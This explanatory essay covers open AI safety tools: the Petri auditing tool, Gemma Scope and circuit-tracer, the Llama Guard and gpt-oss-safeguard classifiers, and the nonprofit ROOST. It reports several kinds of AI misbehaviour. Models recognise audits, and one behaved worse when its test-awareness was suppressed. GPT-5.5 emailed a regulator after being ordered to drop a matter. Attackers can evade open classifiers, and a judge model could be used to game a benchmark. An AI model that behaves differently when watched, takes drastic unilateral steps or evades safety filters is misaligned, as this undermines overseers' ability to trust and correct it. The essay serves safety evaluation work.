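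Models do recognise the audits. Ahlqvist and colleagues cite earlier research in which some models voiced suspicion in 17–21% of audits. They also cite research in which models compared audits with real conversations and rated the audit less realistic 95% of the time. Neither figure shows that publication was the cause. Many of the clues come from clumsy simulation, such as incriminating emails that turn up too conveniently, and would also have appeared in a secret version of Petri. Nobody appears to have measured how much publication helps models recognise the audits.

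Anthropic tried to remove some of these clues in the second version. A classifier checked each of the auditor's messages and triggered a rewrite if the message seemed implausible. Researchers also edited the seeds to add specific names and places and make opportunities to misbehave less obvious. On Claude models, the two measures together reduced voiced suspicion by a median of 47.3%, compared with 37.2% for the classifier alone and 21.7% for the edited seeds alone. At the combined median, a model that had voiced suspicion in 20 out of 100 audits would do so in about 11.

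This also made some models appear to take fewer drastic actions. Anthropic's researchers read the transcripts and found that a likely reason was that the models had overlooked the better-hidden opportunities, so their behaviour may not have improved even though their scores had. Meridian's current version leaves the realism filter off by default.

The third version came with an add-on called Dish, which Meridian built with UK AISI. In an ordinary audit, the auditor has to invent the target's system prompt and tools. With Dish, the auditor still plays the user, but the target runs inside real coding software, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex CLI, with that software's own prompt and tools.

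To measure the effect, Ahlqvist and colleagues showed each target model an audit transcript next to a real one and asked which was more realistic. A model that could not tell them apart would choose the audit about 50% of the time. Dish raised that rate from 9% to 21% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the other four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, still chose the audit at most 3% of the time.

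They also tested a method called critique refinement, in which a second copy of the target criticises the auditor's drafts and chooses the most convincing one. On a broader set of scenarios, this raised the figure from 10% to 26% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5. The method uses much more computing power than an ordinary audit and gives the audited model some influence over its own test. The researchers saw no sign that a model had used that influence to warn the copy under audit.

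*Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* describes a simpler approach, which was to give the auditor a tool that wrote more human-sounding messages. The individual messages were harder to tell from real ones, but the audits as a whole were no more realistic.

Greater realism can also change which model looks safest. Critique refinement raised the concerning-behaviour scores of Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash but lowered GPT-5.5's. In ordinary audits, many of GPT-5.5's bad scores came from drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator, that it took when it found proof of wrongdoing, was bluntly ordered to drop the matter and could reach nobody else. The more realistic audits never combined these circumstances. They more often placed a harmful request inside routine work, and Sonnet 4.6 went along with such requests more readily.

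The ordinary audits therefore made Anthropic's models look better relative to GPT-5.5 than the realistic ones did, which may not have been intentional. The researchers could discover this because they were able to change how the auditor worked and rerun the same seeds, whereas a competitor could not have discovered it from the published scores alone.

A tester worried that models will recognize the test scenarios can run Petri's public software with private seeds. Models could not have learned those scenarios from the internet, though they might still notice the auditor's habits. But outsiders would have to trust that the scenarios were fair, and competing labs could compare results on them only if one lab showed the others its seeds or all of them used the same outside tester.

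## Gemma Scope and circuit-tracer: whether open interpretability tools also advance capabilities

Petri evaluates a model by its behaviour, so a model that detects an audit can mislead the auditor. Following the model's internal computation would give researchers a second source of evidence, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both published tools for this. But understanding how a model works may also help engineers build a better one. Critics therefore worry that interpretability releases cause capability diffusion, the spread of knowledge or tools that help others build stronger models.

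### What Google DeepMind gave away

Gemma Scope is a set of more than 400 sparse autoencoders that cover every layer of the two smaller Gemma 2 models and a few layers of the largest (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024). The cost of training had kept researchers outside industry from attempting anything this comprehensive. Google used more than a fifth as much computing power as went into training GPT-3, and stored about 22 million gigabytes of data. The licence lets anyone, including competitors, use the autoencoders as long as they credit Google.

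In December 2025 Google DeepMind released a second version of Gemma Scope, built for Gemma 3. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* lists ten models, a basic and a chat version in each of five sizes from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The release also has more components for tracing how information moves between layers. By then the team had made basic research on autoencoders a lower priority, after reporting earlier that year that a much simpler technique was better than autoencoders at spotting harmful requests. Labs are presumably more willing to release a tool when they no longer expect it to put them ahead.

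### From two numbers to a graph

A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations, which it passes through a series of layers. The model seems to represent more concepts than an activation has numbers, so each number helps represent many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is meant to separate these concepts by rewriting each activation as a sum of a few "features" from a large learned dictionary.

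A tiny hypothetical model has activations with only two numbers. When it reads "Dallas", it produces the activation (3, 4). The autoencoder's dictionary has three features: cattle (1, 0), oil (0, 1) and Texas (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could rebuild the activation exactly as 3 × cattle + 4 × oil, or as 5 × Texas.

During training, the autoencoder learns to minimise

squared reconstruction error + λ × number of active features,

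where λ is the price of using one more feature. Both versions have an error of zero, but the first costs 2λ and the second only λ, so training favours "Texas". Gemma Scope's dictionaries have between about 16,000 and a million features each. The features come without names, and researchers label them afterwards by looking at the passages that activate them.

An attribution graph shows how features influence one another and the model's answer. To draw one, researchers replace part of each layer with a transcoder, which is similar to an autoencoder but imitates the output of the part it replaces. They add a correction for the transcoder's errors so that the modified model behaves exactly like the original on the prompt being studied. One feature's influence on another is its strength times the weight of the connection between them. If the "Texas" feature has a strength of 5 and its connection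 to "say Austin" has a weight of 0.4, it contributes 2. The graph shows only the largest contributions, as arrows.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used this method to study how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed the model going from Dallas to Texas to Austin, along with some shortcuts. Because a graph describes only the substitute model, the researchers also intervened in the real one. When they suppressed its Texas features and activated its California features, it answered "Sacramento". They found the graphs satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

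Two months later Anthropic released circuit-tracer, software that draws these graphs for open-weight models and lets users change a feature to see how the answer changes. *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) credits the software to two participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme. Users can view the graphs on a public website, Neuronpedia. For Gemma 2 models, the software uses transcoders that Google had trained for Gemma Scope, so Anthropic could build on a competitor's work without negotiating.

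### What other researchers have done with the tools

Some researchers have used the tools to study how models work. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) used Gemma Scope 2 to examine what further training changes inside a model. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extended circuit tracing to a Gemma model that accepts images, and *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) extended it to models of cell biology.

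Others have improved the tools. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) tries to reduce the large amount of human work needed to group and label the features in a graph. *CLT-Forge* (2026) is a library for training transcoders that span several layers. Large models remain difficult. *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) reports tests on models of up to 14 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading ones. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) used the software to look for signs of planning, but kept only the 7,500 most influential features in each graph because larger graphs fit poorly in memory.

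A shared set of autoencoders also helps researchers check one another's claims. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh and Mathai, 2026) compared the features of autoencoders trained on different amounts of data with those of one trained on 500 million tokens. For one design on the smallest Gemma 2 model, only 2% of the features matched after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. Two groups that each train an autoencoder on little data may therefore end up discussing different features. If both use Gemma Scope, they can refer to the same feature by number.

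The benefit to safety is harder to find. Christopher Potts, a linguist who strongly supports the field, admitted in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) that he had no safety success story to point to. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began flattering users excessively, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour and fixed it with no public sign that interpretability had helped. Anthropic has since used interpretability in an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. When it suppressed internal signs that the model suspected a test, the model sometimes behaved worse. But Anthropic had private access to the model, which the published tools do not provide.

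### Induction heads and the H3 architecture

The best-known case of interpretability research contributing to capabilities work began in 2022, when Anthropic researchers published a description of induction heads, parts of a model that continue repeated patterns. If a text mentions "Hannah Lopez" and later "Hannah", an induction head makes "Lopez" more likely. The researchers argued that induction heads might explain most of a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt.

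Most language models are transformers, which use attention to compare each token with all the earlier ones. Doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the computation this takes. State space models avoid this by keeping a running summary, but in 2022 they were clearly worse at language. *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao et al., 2022) used the Anthropic research to find out why.

The researchers trained small models on two toy tasks. In the induction head task, a model had to recall which token had followed a special marker. Attention scored 100%, while two existing state space designs scored 36% and 7%, where guessing would give 5%. In the second task, the model had to recall the value paired with a given key. The researchers concluded that state space models were bad at remembering particular tokens and at comparing tokens with one another. They designed a new layer, H3, to do both,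 and it scored 100% on the first task and 99.8% on the second.

The improvement carried over to real text. H3's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next token, was 21.0, compared with 20.6 for a transformer and 24.0 for the better of the two older designs. A hybrid with two attention layers scored 19.6, beating the transformer. Larger hybrids also generated text 2.4 times faster than transformers.

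The diagnosis came from Anthropic's finding. The second toy task was older, but existing designs did fairly well on it (86% and 78%), so it would not have exposed the problem nearly as clearly. Most of the solution came from elsewhere. Fu and colleagues built H3 from existing state space models and an older idea called linear attention, and wrote a new algorithm to make it run efficiently on graphics chips.

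*Mamba* (2023), a successor to H3, used the induction head task as one of its tests, and AI21 and Nvidia have since released large language models that combine Mamba layers with attention. These models weaken an objection raised in *Interpretability externalities case study*, a 2023 forum discussion of H3, that no advance inspired by interpretability had lasted as models grew. Potts also credits induction heads with leading to better state space models. Still, Mamba added important ideas of its own, and nobody has shown how much later it would have arrived without the Anthropic paper.

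### Autoencoders as training tools

More recent work uses autoencoders directly to improve models. In spring 2026 Alibaba published its own suite for seven of its Qwen models. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), the accompanying report, cites Gemma Scope and presents autoencoders as a practical tool for developing models as well as studying them. Qwen models sometimes put Chinese words into English replies, so the team identified features that were active when this happened and penalised them during further training. Endless repetition was too rare for the model to learn to avoid, so the team amplified the features linked to it to produce more examples for training.

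Both examples make a model more pleasant to use without making it much more capable. But Alibaba Cloud promotes the suite more broadly as a way to "improve" models, and reports that using it to write extra examples of toxic text made training data about 15 times as efficient.

*Teach the Way It Thinks* (Jing, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer example of a capability gain. It used autoencoders to choose and order maths problems for training. A 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 49.5% to 52.6%, and the model reached a target score in 42% fewer steps. A 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 60.0% to 61.9%. Part of the gain did not require autoencoders, because ordering the problems by existing difficulty labels raised the smaller model's score to 50.6%. *Follow the Features* (2026) applies a similar idea to teaching models to follow instructions.

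Google's contribution to these results was small. Gemma Scope's autoencoders fit only Gemma 2 models, so Alibaba and the Tsinghua University team behind the maths study trained their own. Alibaba's training recipe also draws more on a 2024 OpenAI paper than on Google's. Google did show that a lab could build a complete suite for a family of models and that other researchers would use it. The results also come from fairly small models, and the leading labs have not disclosed whether they train their best models this way.

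### Published tests and safeguards

A published test can help a developer more directly if it can also be used as a training environment. A hacking exercise in Inspect has a sandbox, a goal and an automatic check for success, and reinforcement learning requires the same things. A developer could have a model attempt the exercise a thousand times and reinforce whatever it did in the successful attempts. This would be deliberate, unlike the accidental contamination that can spoil a test.

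No lab appears to have disclosed using a published safety test to make a model more capable in this way, though a lab that did so would have little reason to announce it. The nearest documented case is again the induction head task. The H3 and Mamba papers trained small models on it to compare designs, but did not use it to train a product. Publishing the task saved little work, because an engineer can write it in minutes once they know it matters. A realistic hacking environment may take months to build, so publishing one saves other developers much more work.

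Interpretability researchers also showed in 2024 that knowledge of an open model's internals can help people remove its safeguards, although users could already do this cheaply by other means.

### Whether publication helps defenders or attackers

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, offer a framework for deciding whether a publication does more to prevent misuse or to enable it. An attacker benefits only if they can use the knowledge and would not have obtained it anyway. The attackers who benefit most are therefore in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it.

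The same two conditions apply to defenders, along with three more. Publication has to attract people to work on a defence, an effective defence has to be possible, and users have to be able to adopt it without too much expense or effort. Software flaws usually meet these conditions, because programmers can often write a fix within weeks and automatic updates distribute it. But AI misuse often exploits ordinary habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the phone, which a software update can't fix. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication will do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of AI cases. They leave aside publication's other benefits, such as faster scientific progress.

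They also ask how easily attackers can turn defensive knowledge to their own use. With Gemma Scope, this may be fairly easy. Lieberum and colleagues suggested that other researchers use it to fix jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, and to find new ones. Finding new jailbreaks helps a developer who can retrain the model, but it also helps an attacker.

Shevlane and Dafoe's framework needs some adjustment to cover capability diffusion, because a competitor that builds a stronger model is not attacking anyone. They suggest it could also apply to people who cause harm because they give safety a low priority, in which case a careless lab would take the attacker's place.

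On this view, Gemma Scope looks like a good release. Trained weights mainly help people who cannot afford to train their own, here mostly universities and small nonprofits, while Alibaba could pay for its own suite. The induction heads paper was riskier because it contained an idea, and ideas are most useful to highly skilled groups. Fu and colleagues used this one to design a new architecture within nine months.

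People also disagree more deeply about which field needs new ideas more. In the forum discussion of H3, one side argued that capabilities researchers would gain more from any general advance in interpretability, because they have an easier problem and far more people. Another participant replied that if there are already many ways to make models stronger, one more adds little, while one workable idea could be very valuable to safety researchers, who have few. This reply is convincing for an idea that solves a specific safety problem, but less so for a general account of how transformers work, which may suggest dozens of improvements to people looking for them.

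### A hypothetical release, measured in months

Suppose Lab A builds a tool that traces why a model deceives its users. While using it, the lab learns which training data teach a model the most. It can't publish the tool without also revealing how to find that data.

Competitors would discover the data method on their own in 10 months. If A publishes it, they can use it in 2 months, which is 8 months sooner. Suppose the method makes their overall progress 5% faster. Over those 8 months they gain 8 × 0.05 = 0.4 months, so their models become dangerous about 12 days earlier.

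Safety researchers outside the labs would have needed 6 months to build a similar tool. They can learn to use A's in 1 month, which saves them 5. If they do a fifth of all the relevant safety research, the field as a whole gains about 1 month.

The release therefore gives the world an extra month of safety work but leaves it 12 fewer days to prepare. The release would do more harm than good if the method sped up competitors' progress by more than 12.5%. At 15%, for example, they would gain 1.2 months.

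The result depends heavily on how much the method speeds up progress, which is the hardest of these numbers to estimate. Jing and colleagues found a 42% saving, well above 12.5%, but only for one stage of training one small model. A lab also spends time collecting data, building infrastructure and testing, so its overall progress would speed up by much less.

### Would competitors soon have found the same thing?

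Supporters of publication often reply that competitors would soon have made the same discovery. This can happen, as in autumn 2023, when two groups published work on sparse autoencoders for language models within weeks of each other. If the competitors in the earlier example needed only 3 months instead of 10, A would give away a head start of 1 month, equivalent to about a day and a half of progress.

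The reply is weaker if safety researchers would have gotten the discovery even without A's release. If a competitor would have built the same tool in 3 months and published it, A's release saves outside researchers much less time. The release is no less useful to those researchers if the competitor would have kept the tool secret. A lab that makes this argument has to consider whether its competitors would have published the discovery.

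A lab deciding whether to publish an interpretability tool also has to consider developers less capable than its strongest competitor. Shevlane and Dafoe warn that a discovery OpenAI would have made next month might have taken a smaller developer years.

They also reject the argument that a publication is harmless because somebody else would soon have published the same thing. If five labs all reason this way, all five may publish something each would have preferred to keep secret. They recommend that researchers instead ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. This is a sensible test for a norm, but it can be poor advice for a lab acting alone, since keeping a finding secret achieves little if a competitor publishes it the next week.

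The effects of past releases are limited evidence about the effects of future ones. Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, expect a small number of publications to have most of the impact, so five harmless ones do not show that the sixth will be harmless. They also suspect that interpretability has rarely improved models because it is still not very good, and that better tools would help both safety and capabilities.

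### Sharing more with fewer people

Hobbhahn and Chan recommend showing risky findings to a few trusted people and organisations first, and publishing the rest widely. A joint safety venture could do this among competing labs, and could also cover material that no lab would publish. Lindsey and colleagues studied Claude with a dictionary of 30 million features, but outsiders can use circuit-tracer only on models whose weights they have. If Anthropic and Google found the same sign of deception in Claude and Gemma, they could look for it together in Gemini only through a private exchange.

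The venture's disadvantage is that its members would be the companies best able to use a finding to build a stronger model. If lab A in the example shared its tool only with lab B, B would still get the data method 8 months early, while outside safety researchers would save no time. The venture would be the better choice only if B did enough safety research to make up for this or agreed not to use the data method.

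In an opinion that Hobbhahn and Chan collected, Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed something similar for the whole field. He imagined a large community that would share research freely among its members but not with outsiders, and promise not to use it to advance capabilities. If competing labs made such a promise, the legal risk would depend on how broad it was. A company can normally limit what a partner does with its confidential information, so Anthropic could let Google use its feature dictionary only for safety tests. It would be much riskier for every member to promise never to use interpretability to improve its models, because that would limit how they compete on quality, as Volkswagen and BMW did with exhaust cleaning. Either promise would also be hard to enforce, since engineers would still remember any good ideas when they returned to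 their ordinary work.

Neel Nanda, who later helped lead Gemma Scope, opposed this degree of secrecy. He argued that interpretability was still too weak to be very dangerous, and that a young field needed many researchers who could build on one another's work. His argument is strongest for tools that work on open models, which thousands of people can already study. It is weaker for discoveries about a lab's best models, which few outsiders could check and a competitor might be able to use immediately.

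## Llama Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard: safety classifiers anyone can download

Researchers use evaluation and interpretability tools to study a model, but a company runs a safety classifier while customers are using its product. The classifier's mistakes therefore affect the public directly, by letting a harmful reply through or blocking a harmless question.

Meta published Llama Guard in December 2023, and OpenAI published gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025. Both are language models that label text. Llama Guard comes with a list of harms that Meta trained it to recognise, whereas developers using gpt-oss-safeguard have to supply the rules. This difference affects whether many competitors using the same classifier would end up refusing the same requests.

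### One question about a tiger

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and a chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo. The model receives the conversation, a numbered list of harm categories and an instruction to judge either the user or the chatbot. It should label the user's message "safe" and the chatbot's reply "unsafe", followed by the code for criminal planning. A developer can also set a threshold for the probability that the model assigns to "unsafe" as its first word.

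To train the model, Meta took opening messages from a dataset Anthropic had published, used a Llama model to write replies, and had its own experts label everything under six categories that Meta had chosen. It used about three quarters of the resulting 13,997 labelled pairs for training, which took only 500 steps on a single machine with eight graphics chips.

gpt-oss-safeguard takes a written policy and a piece of content, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), and returns a verdict with its reasoning. Suppose a classified-ads site forbids users to seek wild animals for sale. The model should reason that a tiger is a wild animal and the user wants to buy one, and report a violation. A wildlife charity whose policy forbids only encouraging theft or cruelty should get the opposite verdict on the same question, and a violation for the chatbot's reply. Either organisation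 can change its rules by editing a document, without training anything.

The two designs overlap, because a developer can also give Llama Guard a different list of categories. Inan and colleagues tested this on prompts that OpenAI had labelled under its own policy. On a measure where 1 is perfect, Llama Guard scored 0.837 with Meta's categories, 0.847 with short descriptions of OpenAI's, and 0.872 with those descriptions plus a few examples of each category. The descriptions alone raised the score only slightly, either because the model had learned most of its judgement from Meta's labels or because the two companies already agreed about most prompts.

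### What they cost to run and how often they are right

Llama Guard 4, from April 2025, has 12 billion parameters, runs on a single graphics chip and judges images as well as text. NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b* lists its licence as the Llama 4 Community License. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission under this licence, so it isn't fully open and excludes some of Meta's largest competitors. Meta has since used the permissive Apache 2.0 licence for a newer general-purpose model (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Muse Glimmer*).

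OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, which judges only text, under the Apache 2.0 licence. The larger version has 117 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion at a time, and it fits on one high-end data-centre chip, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*. The smaller version has 21 billion parameters and needs 16 gigabytes of graphics memory, as TechInformed reported, so it can run on a good gaming computer.

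In Meta's own tests, Llama Guard 4 caught 69% of unsafe English replies and wrongly flagged 11% of safe ones, according to its Hugging Face model card, *Llama-Guard-4-12B*. In seven other languages it caught only 43%. If a chatbot gives 10,000 English replies and 100 are unsafe, at these rates the classifier would catch 69, miss 31 and wrongly flag 1,089 safe ones. Meta's test examples are probably harder than ordinary conversation, so there should be fewer false alarms in practice, but a developer who blocks every flagged reply will still annoy many customers.

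OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares the two models with GPT-5 and with Safety Reasoner, the private tool OpenAI based them on. In the internal test, a model had to judge each text correctly under several policies at once. The other two columns give F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful texts a model catches with the share of texts it flags that are harmful.

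| Model | Internal test | OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5 (reasoning version) | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |

The models are more accurate than their internal scores suggest. A model that judges each of seven policies correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, gets all seven right only 48% of the time. The smaller open model does about as well as the larger one on the two public datasets, so a developer on a small budget may lose little accuracy by choosing it.

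Reasoning takes a lot of computing power, however. In some recent launches, OpenAI used as much as 16% of its total computing power for safety reasoning. To reduce this, it uses a small, fast classifier to select the content that needs a closer look. OpenAI also found that a conventional classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than a reasoning model.

Suppose a site receives a million messages a day, and the reasoning model costs 50 times as much per message as the fast classifier. If each fast check costs one unit, checking every message with the reasoning model costs 50 million units a day. Checking every message with the fast classifier and sending only 2% on to the reasoning model costs 2 million. But harmful messages that the fast classifier misses never reach the reasoning model, so the fast classifier has to be set to flag too much rather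 than too little.

### Newer classifiers and the lack of neutral comparisons

Classifiers tend to do best on their own developer's rules. On Meta's test prompts, the original Llama Guard scored 0.945 and OpenAI's hosted moderation service scored 0.764. On OpenAI's prompts, OpenAI's service scored slightly higher, 0.856 against 0.847. Meta left competitors out of its Llama Guard 4 tests, saying that most of them follow different policies. That is a fair reason, but the omission leaves people choosing a classifier without a common test.

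Many more open classifiers are now available. Qwen (2025), Alibaba's model team, released Qwen3Guard, which assigns a risk level as well as a category. Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* presents a classifier for text and images with 3 billion parameters, and reports that it outperforms models up to seven times its size.

Two models released in October 2026 make it cheaper for developers to apply policies they write themselves, because they no longer need a large reasoning model to do it. Zentropi's *Meet CoPE-B-S1* (2026) describes a model that answers many policy questions at once for roughly the cost of one. Musubi's PolicyLM has only 1.7 billion parameters and returns a score for each category quickly enough for live chat.

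Independent comparisons of safety classifiers are hard to find. *Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (Cyril, 2026) compared classifiers on safety, cost and speed for Red Hat, but some of them were Red Hat's own. *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026) came out jointly with Musubi to mark PolicyLM's launch. Its advice that developers start by measuring a model's accuracy on their own policy is still good.

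The most detailed outside check is old and tested the original Llama Guard. MLCommons, the benchmark consortium, used the classifier to judge 560,170 replies from 13 chatbots, and three people then labeled a sample of 1,320 replies (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024, *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*). The labelers judged unsafe only 358 of the 660 replies that Llama Guard had flagged, as well as 88 of the 660 it had passed. The check was not fully independent, since Meta employees were among the paper's many contributors.

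### How Meta's classifier came to use a common list of harms

Llama Guard's original six categories included violence and hate, sexual content, and criminal planning. Meta called them a sample because no standard existed. At about the same time, MLCommons set up a working group on AI safety, which wrote a list of 13 hazards over ten weeks. A small group did most of the writing, with comments from weekly meetings that typically drew more than 100 people. Contributors to the MLCommons paper worked at Meta, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and many other places, and two had also worked on Llama Guard.

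Meta and MLCommons each adopted the other's work. MLCommons chose Llama Guard as its judge because the weights were open and MLCommons could examine how the model worked. It also adapted the classifier to its new list of categories, according to AIwire's *MLCommons Announces AI Safety v0.5 Proof of Concept* (2024). Meta then replaced its own categories with the consortium's. Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-1B* lists 13 categories based on the MLCommons taxonomy, and Llama Guard 4 adds one for misuse of tools that run code.

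A company that downloads Llama Guard today therefore gets a list of categories that Meta's competitors helped to write, as Meta interprets it. Other companies' software can include the list too. According to Mozilla.ai's documentation, its *Llama Guard* integration has a template with all 14 categories already filled in, whereas its *gpt-oss-safeguard* integration requires the developer to supply a policy.

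Meta has not updated its list of categories to match the consortium's. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the first full version of the MLCommons benchmark, which has 12 categories because it treats elections as a kind of specialised advice. Llama Guard 4 came out later but still lists elections separately.

The definitions differ too. The benchmark accepts medical advice with a disclaimer, but under Llama Guard 4's written definition, any reply containing specialised medical advice is a violation. A company that used the classifier to prepare for the benchmark could therefore block answers that the benchmark allows, such as a chatbot recommending a painkiller and telling the user to check with a pharmacist.

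An adopter can remove a category it doesn't want, because Meta trained the original model to ignore harms that aren't listed in its instructions. The benchmark also lets users leave out sexual content and specialised advice where they are harmless. A startup that sells a medical chatbot would quickly notice that the classifier was flagging medical advice and remove that category. Most adopters have less reason to examine the defaults, so Meta's judgement about a borderline joke or a violent story is probably adopted more widely than its judgement about medicine.

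### Whose rules the adopters follow

If labs B and C both install Llama Guard with its default categories and begin refusing the same requests, *Gibson v. Cendyn* would protect them as long as each decided separately, just as it would with a default threshold. A plaintiff would have a slightly stronger case here, because competitors wrote the list of categories together and continue to meet. But they were defining what a benchmark should measure, and nothing in the benchmark requires a lab to block anything. Ghosh and colleagues describe the main hazards as a minimum and expect some companies to be stricter. The risk would rise sharply if members also promised to use the classifier or agreed on a common threshold.

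An agreement is even harder to infer when users write their own policies. If lab B's policy allows detailed questions about explosives from mining engineers and lab C's does not, customers who dislike C's refusals can go to B. Each lab's drafts would also show how it arrived at its rules. OpenAI doesn't run gpt-oss-safeguard for its users, so it doesn't need to see their policies and has little opportunity to act as the hub in a hub-and-spoke arrangement.

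The model may still reflect some of OpenAI's judgement. OpenAI developed the method by rewarding a model for reaching the same conclusions as human experts, and those conclusions probably affect how the open version applies a vague phrase such as "graphic violence". A developer can check the model's reasoning for this influence, but OpenAI warns that the reasoning may include invented content that doesn't reflect the developer's policy.

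Safety rules can also spread as written policies. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) introduced ready-made policies that developers can give to gpt-oss-safeguard. If hundreds of companies copy them unchanged, the result will resemble a fixed list, though one that is easier to edit. OpenAI published the policies for everyone, which is legally safer in Europe than sending them privately to a few competitors.

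Companies have also met to work on their policies together. In 2026 OpenAI hosted a hackathon on child safety for 16 members of the Tech Coalition, an industry group. Eleven companies tried text classifiers, mostly gpt-oss-safeguard, which they found could help turn long internal policy documents into usable instructions, according to Tech Coalition's *Initiate 2026* (2026). The organisers hoped for "more consistent safety standards across platforms".

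Few people would object to consistent rules against child abuse, and most of that material is already illegal. A similar meeting about how much medical advice or legal sexual content to allow would be riskier, because companies compete for customers on those choices. Participants can reduce the risk by helping one another with the software without sharing their draft policies.

### Small developers and determined attackers

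An attacker who has a classifier's weights can study the classifier offline. The resulting harm depends on who relies on it and what happens when it fails.

Suppose a small company's chatbot receives 1,000 harmful requests a month, 950 from people who type the first thing that comes to mind and 50 from people who have learned to evade the classifier. If the classifier catches 69% of the first group and none of the second, it stops about 655 requests that would otherwise get through. The classifier is clearly worth having against scams or harassment. For instructions to make a biological weapon, the 50 requests from skilled users matter most, and a public filter used alone would be a poor defence.

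Small developers can instead use OpenAI's hosted moderation service, which checks text or images that customers send. OpenAI keeps the weights private, so an attacker has to test ideas against the live service, where OpenAI may notice. But a hosted service receives its customers' messages, and Inan and colleagues objected that such services applied policies that customers could not adapt. The hotel cases suggest that a service competitors share also carries more antitrust risk than a downloaded classifier.

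A company can also make a public classifier less predictable by changing the policy it applies, training it further or adding a private filter. This takes skill that the smallest developers often lack, so many will run the same unmodified model. An evasion method that works against one may then work against all of them.

### What the labs keep to themselves

MLCommons was open about its judge in 2024 but keeps the current one secret. The current judge combines several models, and MLCommons does not disclose which ones or how it trained them. A chatbot developer who had the judge could use it as a filter to block every reply it would mark as unsafe. If the judge flags 80 out of 100 unsafe replies, the chatbot would get a perfect score while still giving users the other 20. The official set of 12,000 prompts is also confidential.

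OpenAI's best classifier, Safety Reasoner, is private too. It scored 52.2% on the internal test, about six points more than the larger open model. In biology, OpenAI first uses fast classifiers to find relevant content, then has Safety Reasoner compare it with a detailed taxonomy. This is part of the protection for products such as ChatGPT Agent. The public can download the general method but not the trained system. OpenAI also trained the open gpt-oss-safeguard models without adding any biological or cybersecurity data, although these are two of the fields where misuse could be most damaging.

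Anthropic made a similar choice in 2025, when it described how it trains classifiers to block help with chemical and biological weapons but did not publish the classifiers. Security is a good reason to withhold them. A lab may also want to protect an advantage over competitors, since a filter that blocks dangerous requests without annoying scientists makes its product better. Outsiders can't easily tell how much each reason matters.

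A lab can publish evidence about a classifier without explaining how to evade it. In November, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse, covering its training data, performance across demographic groups and known limitations. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) welcomed the card in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* because platforms had relied on very few classifiers, all opaque, to find previously unknown images. Labs could publish similar cards for the filters on their strongest models, leaving out examples that would help an attacker.

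But a competitor needs more than a model card to repair its own filter. If lab A discovers that a certain kind of disguised question gets past its biology classifier, lab B needs to see the question. Publishing it would also show attackers what to ask, so A has to keep it secret or share it privately with B. Companies already exchange sensitive child-safety information through Lantern, a Tech Coalition programme. At the hackathon, nine companies worked on joining Lantern or using it more fully, in a separate session from the one on downloadable classifiers.

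## ROOST: a nonprofit that maintains safety tools with funding from rivals

A company that downloads a safety classifier still needs software to send flagged posts to a reviewer, record the decision and report crimes. Robust Open Online Safety Tools (ROOST), a US nonprofit, builds this software and gives it away. Rival companies support the work through ROOST, which none of them owns. Its founding partners include Google and OpenAI, which compete in AI, and Discord and Roblox, which compete for young people's time.

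### The launch in Paris

ROOST launched on 10 February 2025 at the AI Action Summit in Paris. It had raised more than $27 million from technology companies and philanthropies for its first four years, according to ROOST's *Leading Technology Companies and Foundations Back New Initiative* (2025). Its founding partners include the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Knight Foundation.

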